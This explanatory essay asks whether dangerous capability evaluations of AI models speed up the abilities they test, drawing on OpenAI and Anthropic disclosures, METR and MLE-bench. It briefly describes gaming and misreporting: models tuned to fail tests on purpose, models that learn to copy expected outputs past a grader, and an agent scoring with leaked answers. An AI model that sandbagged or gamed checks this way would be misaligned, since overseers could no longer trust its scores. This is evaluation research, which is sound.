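# Whether Dangerous Capability Evaluations Speed Up the Capabilities They Measure

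## What these evaluations are and how they could speed development

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI system could do something that enables severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a weapon or carrying out AI research without human help. They measure only ability, while research on alignment studies whether a system is inclined to use it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine such abilities, including deception, political strategy and the ability to escape from a computer system and continue running elsewhere. The group, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit organisations, urged developers to test for these abilities during training and again before release, but also warned that the testing might itself advance or spread them. People who build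 such tests still disagree about how seriously to take that warning.

### How a test works

"Make-me-say", a game Google DeepMind built to study manipulation, illustrates the general form of these evaluations with harmless content. The evaluator gives a language model a word, such as "umbrella", and the model chats with a person who does not know about the game. The model succeeds if the person says the word. A model that succeeds often can steer a conversation toward a goal the other person does not see, which is a skill a manipulator needs.

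The game is a proxy task. Evaluators cannot let a model defraud real people to find out whether it could, so they test a related ability and infer from the result. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines such evaluation as measuring performance on proxy tasks to judge whether a system is near or past a capability threshold, a level of ability that makes severe harm possible. Doing well on a proxy task can be far short of reaching the threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that invited proposals for harder tests in 2025, gave the example of Cybench, a set of multi-step hacking puzzles. Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber ability, but a good score does not show that a model can find the unknown software flaws that elite attackers use.

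A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It need not be public. Many evaluations contain a benchmark, but Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, distinguishes the two in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Her team starts from a specific threat model, an account of how harm would come about, and looks for the experiment that would be most informative about that threat. Generic benchmarks often aren't based on a threat model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, adds that how much a model's help matters depends on who has the model. Advice on running a laboratory may be of little use to a novice without one but very useful to a trained team that has one.

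Some researchers think the label "dangerous capability" is misleading. According to *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), writing malware is more a harmful use of a broad capability than a capability in itself, and the same skill helps people defend networks. That seems right for cyberattacks and automated research. It matters because a test of a broad, useful skill gives ordinary commercial developers a goal to work toward.

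Elicitation is the prompting, tooling or extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a system can do. METR (2024) gives several reasons for this effort: thieves or employees might modify a model, large numbers of users will try many tricks on a released one, and a developer might have tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where evaluators can watch a model attack without touching real machines.

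Evaluators also summarise a system's results across many tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to CSIS, the AI Security Institute, a UK government testing body, reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models complete on their own was doubling every few months.

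Developers have tied decisions to the results of these evaluations. Under what Open Philanthropy calls if-then commitments, a developer promises in advance that if a model reaches a certain threshold, it will tighten security or pause training until better safeguards exist. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Since nobody can run the tests continuously, developers add a safety buffer. They choose a test result that should appear some months, or some amount of computing, before the threshold, and treat that result as the warning. If something causes models to reach the threshold sooner, developers have less time to build the safeguards.

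### What the claim of acceleration says

The claim is that an AI system crosses a capability threshold earlier because a measurement exists or because someone published it. The acceleration is *t*₀ − *t*, where *t* is the crossing date with the measurement and *t*₀ is the date without it. Nobody observes *t*₀. A high score does not establish the claim, because the test is meant to detect the ability. A score that rises after publication does not establish it either.

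Building a test and publishing it are separate decisions with different baselines. A participant in the forum discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* gave one reason to think that publication adds little, because the large laboratories already have internal benchmarks and a public one mostly informs everyone else. If that is true of a given ability, publishing a test barely speeds up development, even where having some test speeds it up a lot.

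Elicitation makes it harder to pin down when a model crosses a capability threshold. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was many months old when researchers showed that it reasoned much better if prompted to write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as a case of overhang, meaning capability that existing systems could show with little further effort but that nobody has yet drawn out. An evaluator who finds such a technique does not make the model more capable in principle, but does bring forward the date when somebody can use the capability, which is the date that matters to anyone worried about misuse.

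### Three things people mean by "becoming a target"

Critics of evaluations often say that a test "becomes a target", meaning that developers start working to raise the score instead of just monitoring it. The phrase covers three different outcomes.

Competing for a high score on an evaluation could have three outcomes. The first is score inflation. Suppose a developer trains a model on the word list from "Make-me-say" and the model learns a stock trick for each word. Its score rises, but it gets no better at steering conversations about anything else. The second is a real gain in the tested ability, where practice at the game makes the model more manipulative in general. The third is a general speed-up, where competition on the game attracts funding or produces training methods that improve AI systems broadly, bringing them closer to thresholds in unrelated fields too.

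Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Of the effects on this list, it covers only score inflation. Shevlane and colleagues describe the same problem without using the name. If developers train models to pass a safety test, whether by accident or to fool an auditor, the test stops indicating risk, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests but polluted on the road. This can happen by accident when tasks are online and end up in the next model's training data. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum essay on good practice in testing, lists leaked solutions among the main drawbacks of publishing tasks.

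So Goodhart's law is a poor argument that evaluations speed up dangerous capabilities. Where it applies in full, the score no longer warns of danger, but the model is no more dangerous than before. Evaluations speed up development when developers use the score to guide training and the model becomes more capable, in which case the score remains accurate. In practice, one training effort probably produces some of each effect, and the proportion depends on how much reinforcement learning on test tasks improves performance on other tasks.

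The general speed-up is the broadest of the three claims and the hardest to attribute to any single test. It has some historical support. *Hashmarks*, a proposal for privacy-preserving benchmarks, credits question-and-answer benchmarks with a crucial role in AI development because they let research groups compare systems fairly and reproduce one another's measurements. But the importance of benchmarks as a whole does not show that one more test, in a field that already has hundreds, noticeably changes the pace.

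### What could leak, and who would use it

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al.) has the fullest early list of these hazards in section 5.2, which lists four kinds of hazardous information.

Results can demonstrate a new offensive technology and so encourage governments to fund weapons programmes, cyberattack units or tools of repression. Datasets are dual-use because anyone who has the test tasks can fine-tune a model on them, meaning train it further on that narrow material. Elicitation techniques help a malicious user get the same behaviour out of a similar model, and the paper advises most caution where finding the technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation. Trained models are a hazard when researchers deliberately make a system dangerous to study it. The paper distinguishes fine-tuning an existing model with off-the-shelf methods from work original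 enough that an academic conference might accept it. It compares the original work to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study them.

Competitive pressure is a separate hazard from these four. Results shared before a release can reveal upcoming products to rivals. Because dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, a rival may also learn that it is behind and reduce its safety work to catch up. This is more a worry about carelessness than about speed, because releasing a finished model two months early with less testing does not mean reaching any capability threshold sooner. Competitive pressure speeds up capabilities only if the rival also puts more people or computing into them than it otherwise would have, or does so earlier. Theorists have built race models to work out when a competitor would do this.

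The list notably omits the use of a test simply to measure progress. A team that wants a model to find software flaws needs a way to tell whether this week's version is better than last week's, and a good public evaluation provides one even if nobody trains on the tasks. A commenter in the forum thread *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV* listed better tools for measuring progress, clear targets and new investment as the ways benchmarks speed up development. Open Philanthropy evidently saw the risk too. Its call offering up to $5 million per project for harder tests also asked for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into optimisation targets.

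The table lists the hazards as routes by which a release could speed up development. Each route works only if the condition in the last column holds.

| What the evaluator releases | Who acts on it | What must be true for development to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Results showing that something is possible | Governments, investors and developers who doubted it | Doubt was holding them back, and they have the means to go ahead |
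| Results showing one developer's lead | That developer's rivals | The lead is news to them, and they respond with more capability work, not just earlier releases or less testing |
| Tasks with a scoring rule, as a yardstick | Developers who want the ability | They have no equally good test of their own, and the lack of one was slowing them down |
| Task datasets, as training material | Developers, and anyone able to fine-tune a model | Practice on these tasks builds an ability that carries over to others |
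| Elicitation techniques | Users and developers of similar models | The technique works on their models, and they would not soon have found it themselves |
| A deliberately dangerous model, or the recipe for it | Whoever obtains it | The work contains an advance that others lack |

Several of these routes lead more readily to proliferation than to acceleration. A criminal group that copies an elicitation technique gains an ability that leading developers already had, so more people can do harm even though the most advanced capabilities have not improved. The condition about finding a technique independently also rules out more cases than one might expect. Paul Christiano, whose research centre housed the team that became METR, wrote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that chain-of-thought prompting appeared several times independently within two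 months of GPT-3's release. An evaluator who had published it in the first week could have brought it forward by at most two months. Christiano adds, however, that the idea spread slowly at first because few people had access to the model and the method did not yet work well.

### Proof that something can be done

In the route in the table's first row, a developer announces that a model has done something, and a follower who had doubted it was possible learns that it is. This can happen without anyone sharing tasks, code or techniques.

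Shevlane and colleagues illustrate the point with the atomic bomb, citing Ord (2022), *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, for the claim that the bomb's most valuable secret in the 1940s was that it was possible at all. Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes a slightly weaker claim, that feasibility was one of the most important secrets. It mattered because the uncertainty was so large. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, or 13 with a shell to reflect neutrons. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimated a pound or two. A government could not tell whether a bomb would take years or decades to build, and Ord compares its position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder loses its stake and only a sufficient bid wins the prize.

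Suppose a follower values success at *v* and believes an attempt costing *c* would succeed with probability *p*. It goes ahead if *pv* > *c*. A rival's demonstration raises its estimate from *p* to *q*, which changes the decision only if *pv* < *c* < *qv*. If success is worth 10 and the attempt costs 3, the follower needs a probability above 0.3. It would therefore start a programme if the demonstration raised its estimate from 0.1 to 0.9. If its estimate was already 0.6, the programme would already be running, though the follower may still enlarge the budget somewhat.

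Proof that something is feasible can also help followers see which of their abandoned approaches to revisit, a benefit this simple model leaves out. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium is mixed evenly with the material that slows the neutrons. In 1940 they calculated, correctly, that such a reactor needs enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. In 1943 Soviet spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Knowing that there must be a way, the physicists reconsidered their assumption of an even mixture and almost immediately found the lattice arrangement that works.

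The case is less clear as evidence about investment. Ord points out that the Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942 and again right after Hiroshima. But in early 1942 its spies had learned that three other powers were working on a bomb, and in August 1945 it faced a rival that had one, so fear could explain both decisions about as well as the proof does. Spies also supplied thousands of pages of technical detail, which by common estimates saved the Soviets one to two years. Publication alone sometimes had no effect. A 1940 Soviet paper on graphite appeared in a leading American journal and would have corrected a serious German error, but the Germans never noticed it.

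How much an evaluation result speeds up AI development depends largely on how much doubt remains about what models can do. In 2023, Christiano accepted that correcting people who underestimate models might lead them to invest more. He argued that the effect is weakest among those who matter most for speed, because researchers who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what they can do, and the companies pushing hardest are limited by chips, money and trained staff, which more enthusiasm does not quickly supply. His argument has since become stronger for cyber ability, where a government institute now publishes the trend and any competent reader can extend it, so leading developers learn very little from another high score a few months after the last.

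Evaluation results can reveal more about feasibility where experts still disagree. In biology, CSIS reports a study in which non-experts given a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A government or an armed group that reads both results has reason not to fund such work. If a later trial found a large effect, those readers would learn something new. An evaluator who expects such a result therefore has more reason to consider what it would reveal about feasibility than one who is about to report another improvement on a cyber range.

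## Checking whether developers want a high score or a low one

A public test helps a developer build an ability only if the developer wants that ability. Developers clearly want high scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks, because better scores help sell the model. On a dangerous capability evaluation, they have reasons to want either a high score or a low one. A high score can force them to add safeguards, tighten security or delay a release, but the same ability may attract customers or speed up the company's own research. Anyone deciding whether to publish a test should work out which reasons are stronger, because developers are unlikely to aim for a high score if it brings them only extra requirements and delays.

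### What a high score costs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets levels called High and Critical, and each requires stronger safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its upcoming model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, encrypted the stored model, and began monitoring everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for extending that monitoring to customers' use. The company also warned that safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

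None of this delayed Astra for long. OpenAI began releasing it on September 3, less than four weeks after the August announcement. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also suggest the restrictions barely slowed the company's research as a whole. In the week after they took effect, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. When a threshold applies to one model, the developer has a reason to want that model to stay below it, but can move computing to other models if it doesn't.

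### How a developer can get a low score honestly

A developer that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything. The evaluator decides how much work to put into elicitation, and fewer attempts, a plain prompt or missing tools will all lower the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability.

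Scoring rules also leave developers room to influence the result. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that someone creating a biological threat would need. OpenAI compares the score with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused many questions, and a refusal earns no credit even if the model could have answered correctly. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. Astra would have reached 80% by answering 10 of those 16 correctly.

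OpenAI published both figures and treats Astra as High in biology. It based that decision on more than this test, because Astra also passed the marks on two of the other three. Still, a developer hoping for a low rating could have published only the 63.33% without stating anything false.

The ability and the score are therefore separate things to want. Let *a* be what a model can do at full elicitation and *e*, between 0 and 1, the fraction that evaluators bring out, so that the recorded score is *s* = *ea*. The developer earns *R*(*a*) from using or selling the ability and *M*(*s*) from advertising the score, and pays *C* for safeguards if *s* reaches the threshold *T*. Its payoff is

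*R*(*a*) + *M*(*s*) − *C* · 1[*s* ≥ *T*],

where the last factor is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose *a* is 80 and *T* is 50. An evaluator who brings out 60% of the ability records 48, and the developer pays nothing for safeguards. If *R* is large and *M* is small compared with *C*, the most profitable course is to train hard and test gently. That is the worst combination for everyone else, since the ability arrives early and the warning arrives late. If *M* is larger than *C*, the developer has a reason to test thoroughly, but also a reason to train toward the test.

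A developer has less reason to test a model gently if it prepares the safeguards before it sees the score. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. To the extent that it has already put the safeguards for that level in place, it gains little from a low score.

### How to find out which side weighs more

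The following checks use information that an outsider can often get.

1. List who would pay for the ability, and which of the developer's own teams would use it. Go by the tasks in the test, because the name of the hazard may suggest something far more specialised.
2. Find out what the developer has to do if the score crosses a threshold, and whether it can sell the useful part of the ability while blocking the rest.
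3. See where the developer publishes the score. A number on a product page beside competitors' results is a selling point.
4. Look at the choices that the developer made at its own discretion, such as the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and who did the rating. If nearly all of them lower the result, the developer probably prefers a low one.
5. Look for a public goal or deadline for the ability.

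These checks give different answers for biology, persuasion, cyberattack and AI research, and sometimes for two tests within the same field.

### Biological weapons and persuasion

Some observers expect that AI researchers won't try to raise bioterrorism scores, because no customer wants that ability and a high score would only bring restrictions. They worry much more about scores for automated research, because that ability would help researchers in their daily work.

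That seems right for tests of steps that only an attacker would take. But much of what OpenAI tests under biology is ordinary laboratory skill. In one set of questions, the model is given a published protocol containing an error and must say how to fix the procedure. In another, it must predict how well altered versions of AAV, a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies, will package their contents. Drug companies would pay for both abilities, and OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes several life-science benchmarks. A publisher can make a biology test a less attractive target by choosing tasks with no commercial use, but those tasks are also the most likely to teach an attacker something.

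The threshold gives OpenAI little reason to want a low score on persuasion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists harmful persuasion among the areas the Preparedness Framework covers, but OpenAI's ratings for Astra cover only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A developer may still not want to advertise a model's skill at manipulation. In *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, Listwan (2024) suggests this is one reason such tests are scarce, and adds that persuasion is harder to define and measure than mathematics. In Google DeepMind experiments that Listwan describes, models moved people's beliefs toward wrong answers by around 10 percentage points, even though the researchers had reminded participants the model might lie.

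Sales firms and political campaigns would pay for models that are good at persuasion, though they would give the skill a more respectable name. So models will probably become more persuasive while developers publish few scores. A public test might matter most to a marketing company that wants to tune a model to be more convincing but has no good way to measure its progress.

### Cyberattack

When OpenAI launched Astra, it used one result as both a warning and an advertisement. *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

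Part of OpenAI's evidence was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company also had experts assess Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a file.

Two days later OpenAI put the same 100% in the opening paragraphs of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, next to the model's records in mathematics and abstract puzzles. The page describes Astra as state of the art in cybersecurity and presents its cyber results in the same format as its coding and office work results. The table gives Astra's scores, those of OpenAI's previous leading model, and the best result OpenAI listed for one of Anthropic's Claude models.

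| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | none |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 55.9% | 12.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 85.4% | 79.1% | none |

OpenAI built the version with recent flaws because it suspected that the older ones were in Astra's training data. The newer version contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Both OpenAI models did far worse on it, perhaps because the older test inflated their scores or because the newer flaws are harder. Astra scored 39%, still about seven times the older model's score. A developer that only wanted to sell Astra could have reported just its 100% on the older test, but judging the danger requires the 39%. During the newer test, Astra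 also found and used two zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI can profit from a high cyber score because it can separate the safer uses from the rest. The version on general sale reviews and patches code but refuses to write demonstration attacks, and the company is opening the stronger abilities to selected defenders through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI was already selling cyber ability months earlier, in April 2026, when it offered selected organisations GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for defensive security work (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model*, 2026). Neowin's article on the successor, *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, put its win over a competitor's model in the headline.

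In cybersecurity, then, the reasons for wanting a high score clearly outweigh the reasons for wanting a low one, and people who group cyberattack with bioterrorism as something developers will not pursue are mistaken. The launch documents show that developers are likely to want high scores on public cyber tests, though they do not show that OpenAI trained Astra toward ExploitBench in particular.

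### AI research as a hazard and a company goal

A system that automates AI research could raise capabilities faster than people can check or control the results. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor with little or no human help. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework for this reason, though it is also working to achieve much of it.

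eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts that in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline and was making strong progress toward the second. It defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

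OpenAI says it wants an automated researcher because it could make advanced AI cheaper, do alignment research and build defences against dangerous systems. The company admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend.

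OpenAI measured its own researchers' use of coding agents and found 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. It used another AI agent to classify whether the agents succeeded, and kept only tasks where it could establish the outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI notes that its supply of computing had grown as well. These figures measure how much work researchers hand over, not how much sooner the next model will arrive, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than one might infer from them.

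Three days before announcing its research intern, OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement. Both claims can be true, because the rating measures one model's ability against a hazard threshold, while the intern is a system working under close direction. But OpenAI set both standards and judged itself against them, and it benefited both times, by meeting a goal it had advertised and by staying under a threshold that would have required more safeguards. Its incentive to stay under the threshold was probably weak this time, because Astra's cyber ability already required the strictest protections.

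Anthropic measures the same thing differently. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as the AI leading. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

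Claude also does the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. The evaluator is a weak check because it may share the first Claude's blind spots.

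The jump to 26% could reflect only a modest improvement in the model or a slightly more generous evaluator, because so much work was already close to AL4 that either change could move many tasks across the line at once. An index of 26% also does not mean that research has become 26% faster.

If Anthropic did bias the result, it is hard to tell in which direction. A high figure advertises Claude and supports the company's public call to slow the industry down, while a low one would make it easier to argue that the risk is under control. If METR (2026) is right, an earlier Anthropic assessment erred on the reassuring side. METR reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. It found that a survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents and questions that were too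 coarse. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely, an omission that understates the danger. Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which would be a much better check than another copy of Claude.

Outsiders would also need to know what the automated work is for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect real automation, and may not show whether automation helps capabilities more than safety. They propose tracking quantities such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing for the AI-driven part. The AI-driven part therefore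 used a larger share of its computing for safety than the rest did, but most of it still went to other purposes. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing, so these figures may understate the effort spent on safety.

OpenAI openly made a dangerous capability a target when it announced a date for an automated researcher. However, neither company's measure gives outsiders tasks to practise on, unlike MLE-bench, OpenAI's public test of machine-learning engineering.

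### Whether companies wanted these abilities anyway

The main objection to blaming evaluations is that companies wanted these abilities before anyone measured them. A model must understand insecure software to write secure software, and a company that employs expensive researchers has a reason to automate their work with or without a benchmark.

OpenAI first published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the levels it now worries about, and Altman announced his research deadlines almost two years later. The public goal might have grown out of the hazard category, but the order would be the same if OpenAI had expected the ability all along and had both feared and wanted it. Its stated reasons for pursuing automated research would hold even if nobody had ever written a test. On motive, the objection is convincing for AI research and for cybersecurity.

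Evaluations could still affect speed, because a company that already wants an ability is the kind that could use a better way to measure it. If nobody wanted a high score, a test could hardly help anyone reach one sooner. The objection therefore rules out one way an evaluation could speed things up, by giving developers a new goal, but leaves open whether the test gives them a useful tool.

How much a public benchmark helps developers depends on what they could build themselves. When OpenAI stopped trusting the older ExploitBench flaws, it assembled a replacement from flaws disclosed within the previous three months. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure research automation with internal records that no outside evaluator has. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. For these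 developers, one more public benchmark for AI research or cyberattacks probably changes little.

Smaller developers may want cyber ability just as much as larger ones, but employ nobody who can collect recent browser flaws and write a program that checks whether an attack worked. A public test could give them both the flaws and the program.

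## Checking whether the test can be used for training

If a public test includes a program that checks answers, a developer can have a model attempt the tasks thousands of times and train it on the attempts that succeeded. The evaluator can judge how practical this is before publishing the test, because it depends on how the test is built.

### How a model learns from an automatic grader

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. An automatic grader is a program that decides without a human whether an attempt succeeded. For example, if the task is to repair faulty software, the grader could run the repaired version and check its output.

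The model makes, say, eight attempts at a task, with some randomness so that they differ, and the grader passes two. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the two successful attempts more likely. Some methods also make those in the failed attempts less likely. The process repeats with the updated model on another task. Nobody has to show the model how to repair software, because the grader picks out the attempts that worked.

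The model learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the evaluator intended. If the expected output is in a file the model can open, the model may learn to copy the file. A grader that can be exploited this way spoils the test for both measurement and training.

Many dangerous capability evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a command line. An agent test consists of tasks, a workspace in which the agent acts, and a grader. A training environment needs little else. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) describes software for training science agents and defines an environment mainly by its possible states, the actions the agent can take, what the agent observes after each action, how actions change the state, and a reward. In an agent test, the workspace provides all of these except the reward, which comes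 from the grader.

A developer still has to add the software that runs the attempts and updates the model, but can reuse it across tests. Narayanan and colleagues turned two existing question sets into environments this way. They gave the agent a calculator for the set of school mathematics problems and access to Wikipedia for the set of general questions.

### Why good tests make good training material

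Shevlane and colleagues recommend that dangerous capability evaluations cover a wide range of difficulty and, where practical, produce a numerical score. A wide range lets researchers watch a model approach a threshold, whereas if every task were extremely hard, models would score zero until they were already dangerous. The range of difficulty and the numerical score also help a model learn if the evaluation is used for training.

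Many training methods compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, so they need some of each. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include at least one success and one failure is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 94% for a task the model solves 30% of the time. It falls to about 8% for a task the model solves 1% or 99% of the time. A test with tasks at many levels of difficulty has some that are useful for training almost any model, and tasks that were too hard become useful as the model improves.

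Narayanan and colleagues ran into this problem when their untrained agent solved only 1% of one set of biology questions. Learning from its own successes would have been very slow, so they first trained it on successful attempts from a larger model. On another set, they chose tasks with a probability proportional to the agent's recent failure rate. A task that the agent solved 20% of the time therefore came up eight times as often as one it solved 90% of the time.

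A numerical score helps with training on long tasks because it can give partial credit. Suppose a task has four stages, and the model passes each with probability 0.3 if it has passed the one before. It completes the whole task less than 1% of the time. In eight attempts, the chance that at least one earns a reward is about 6% if the grader rewards only full completion, and about 94% if it gives credit for the first stage.

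All-or-nothing scoring also loses information when the purpose is measurement. *MLE-World* (2026) describes tests of agents on 17 machine-learning competitions, which are usually scored by whether an agent's entry would have won a medal. In nine of the competitions, no agent's entry won any medal, so the medal rate could not distinguish better agents from worse ones. The researchers mainly used the share of human entries that the agent beat instead. The same change would give a training program a score it could improve in those nine competitions.

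An evaluator could make a test less useful for training by including only very hard tasks and grading them pass or fail. But that test would also give little warning, and giving warning was the reason for building it.

### Raising the score without training the model

The four steps of attempt, score, update and repeat also work when a programmer updates the software around a model rather than the model's parameters. The programmer runs an agent on the test, looks at the score, rewrites the agent's instructions or the way it searches for solutions, and runs it again. Much of the recorded progress on OpenAI's MLE-bench came from this kind of work.

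Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) say in *MLE-bench* that OpenAI built the test to understand the risk of automated engineers speeding up AI research, and they suggest it as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The test consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate predictive models. An agent receives a competition's description and data, has up to 24 hours to build and train its own model, and submits its predictions. The grader scores the predictions and compares the score with those of the human competitors. The main result is the share of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal.

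The tasks cover the wide range of difficulty that Shevlane and colleagues recommend. OpenAI estimates that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the competitions in under two hours each, not counting the time spent training models. Another 38 would take two to ten hours each, and 15 would take longer.

In the original paper, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, winning medals in 16.9% of attempts with AIDE, an agent program designed for Kaggle. OpenAI's older GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE but only 0.8% with MLAB, a general-purpose agent program. Chan and colleagues released the tasks and graders to help others study such agents and to make the risk of acceleration inside AI companies more visible.

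Companies and research groups then built agents to raise the score. The public leaderboard on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page makes it possible to compare agents that used the same model and had the same time limit:

| Model | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE, October 2024: 17.1% | R&D-Agent, May 2025: 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master, June 2025: 29.3% | InternAgent, September 2025: 36.4% |
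| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent, October 2025: 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0, December 2025: 59.6% |

The last pair gained 16 percentage points in under three months with no change of model. The agent builders were using capability the model already had but that earlier agents had not drawn on (overhang). They may also have been fitting their agents to these 75 competitions, and we can't tell from the leaderboard how much each contributed.

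By November 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues had reported 70.7% within the standard 24 hours, equal to the best result they knew of, and 76.0% within 48 hours (*Pro² Agent*, 2026). Their agent records what seems to be holding its solution back, tests possible fixes, and updates its confidence in each as results come in. OpenAI's leaderboard has a higher entry, 77.8% from February 2026, but marks it as using leaked test answers. In one competition, for instance, a field in the data reveals the outcome, so an agent that finds the field can score perfectly without any skill at machine learning.

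The rise from 16.9% to about 70% came from both better models and better agents, and nobody has shown how much of it would have happened without the test. It is also unclear how far the agents' gains carry over to other work. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) argues that changing the agent program alone does not give a model robust skills that transfer, though it proposes a competing method, training the model by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that the gains do carry over. Their agent, using a cheaper Gemini model for most of the work, did about as well as Anthropic's coding agent with Claude Opus 4.7 on PostTrainBench, a separate test of AI development work. However, both tests measure AI development tasks, and doing well on them does not show that an agent would speed up a company's actual research.

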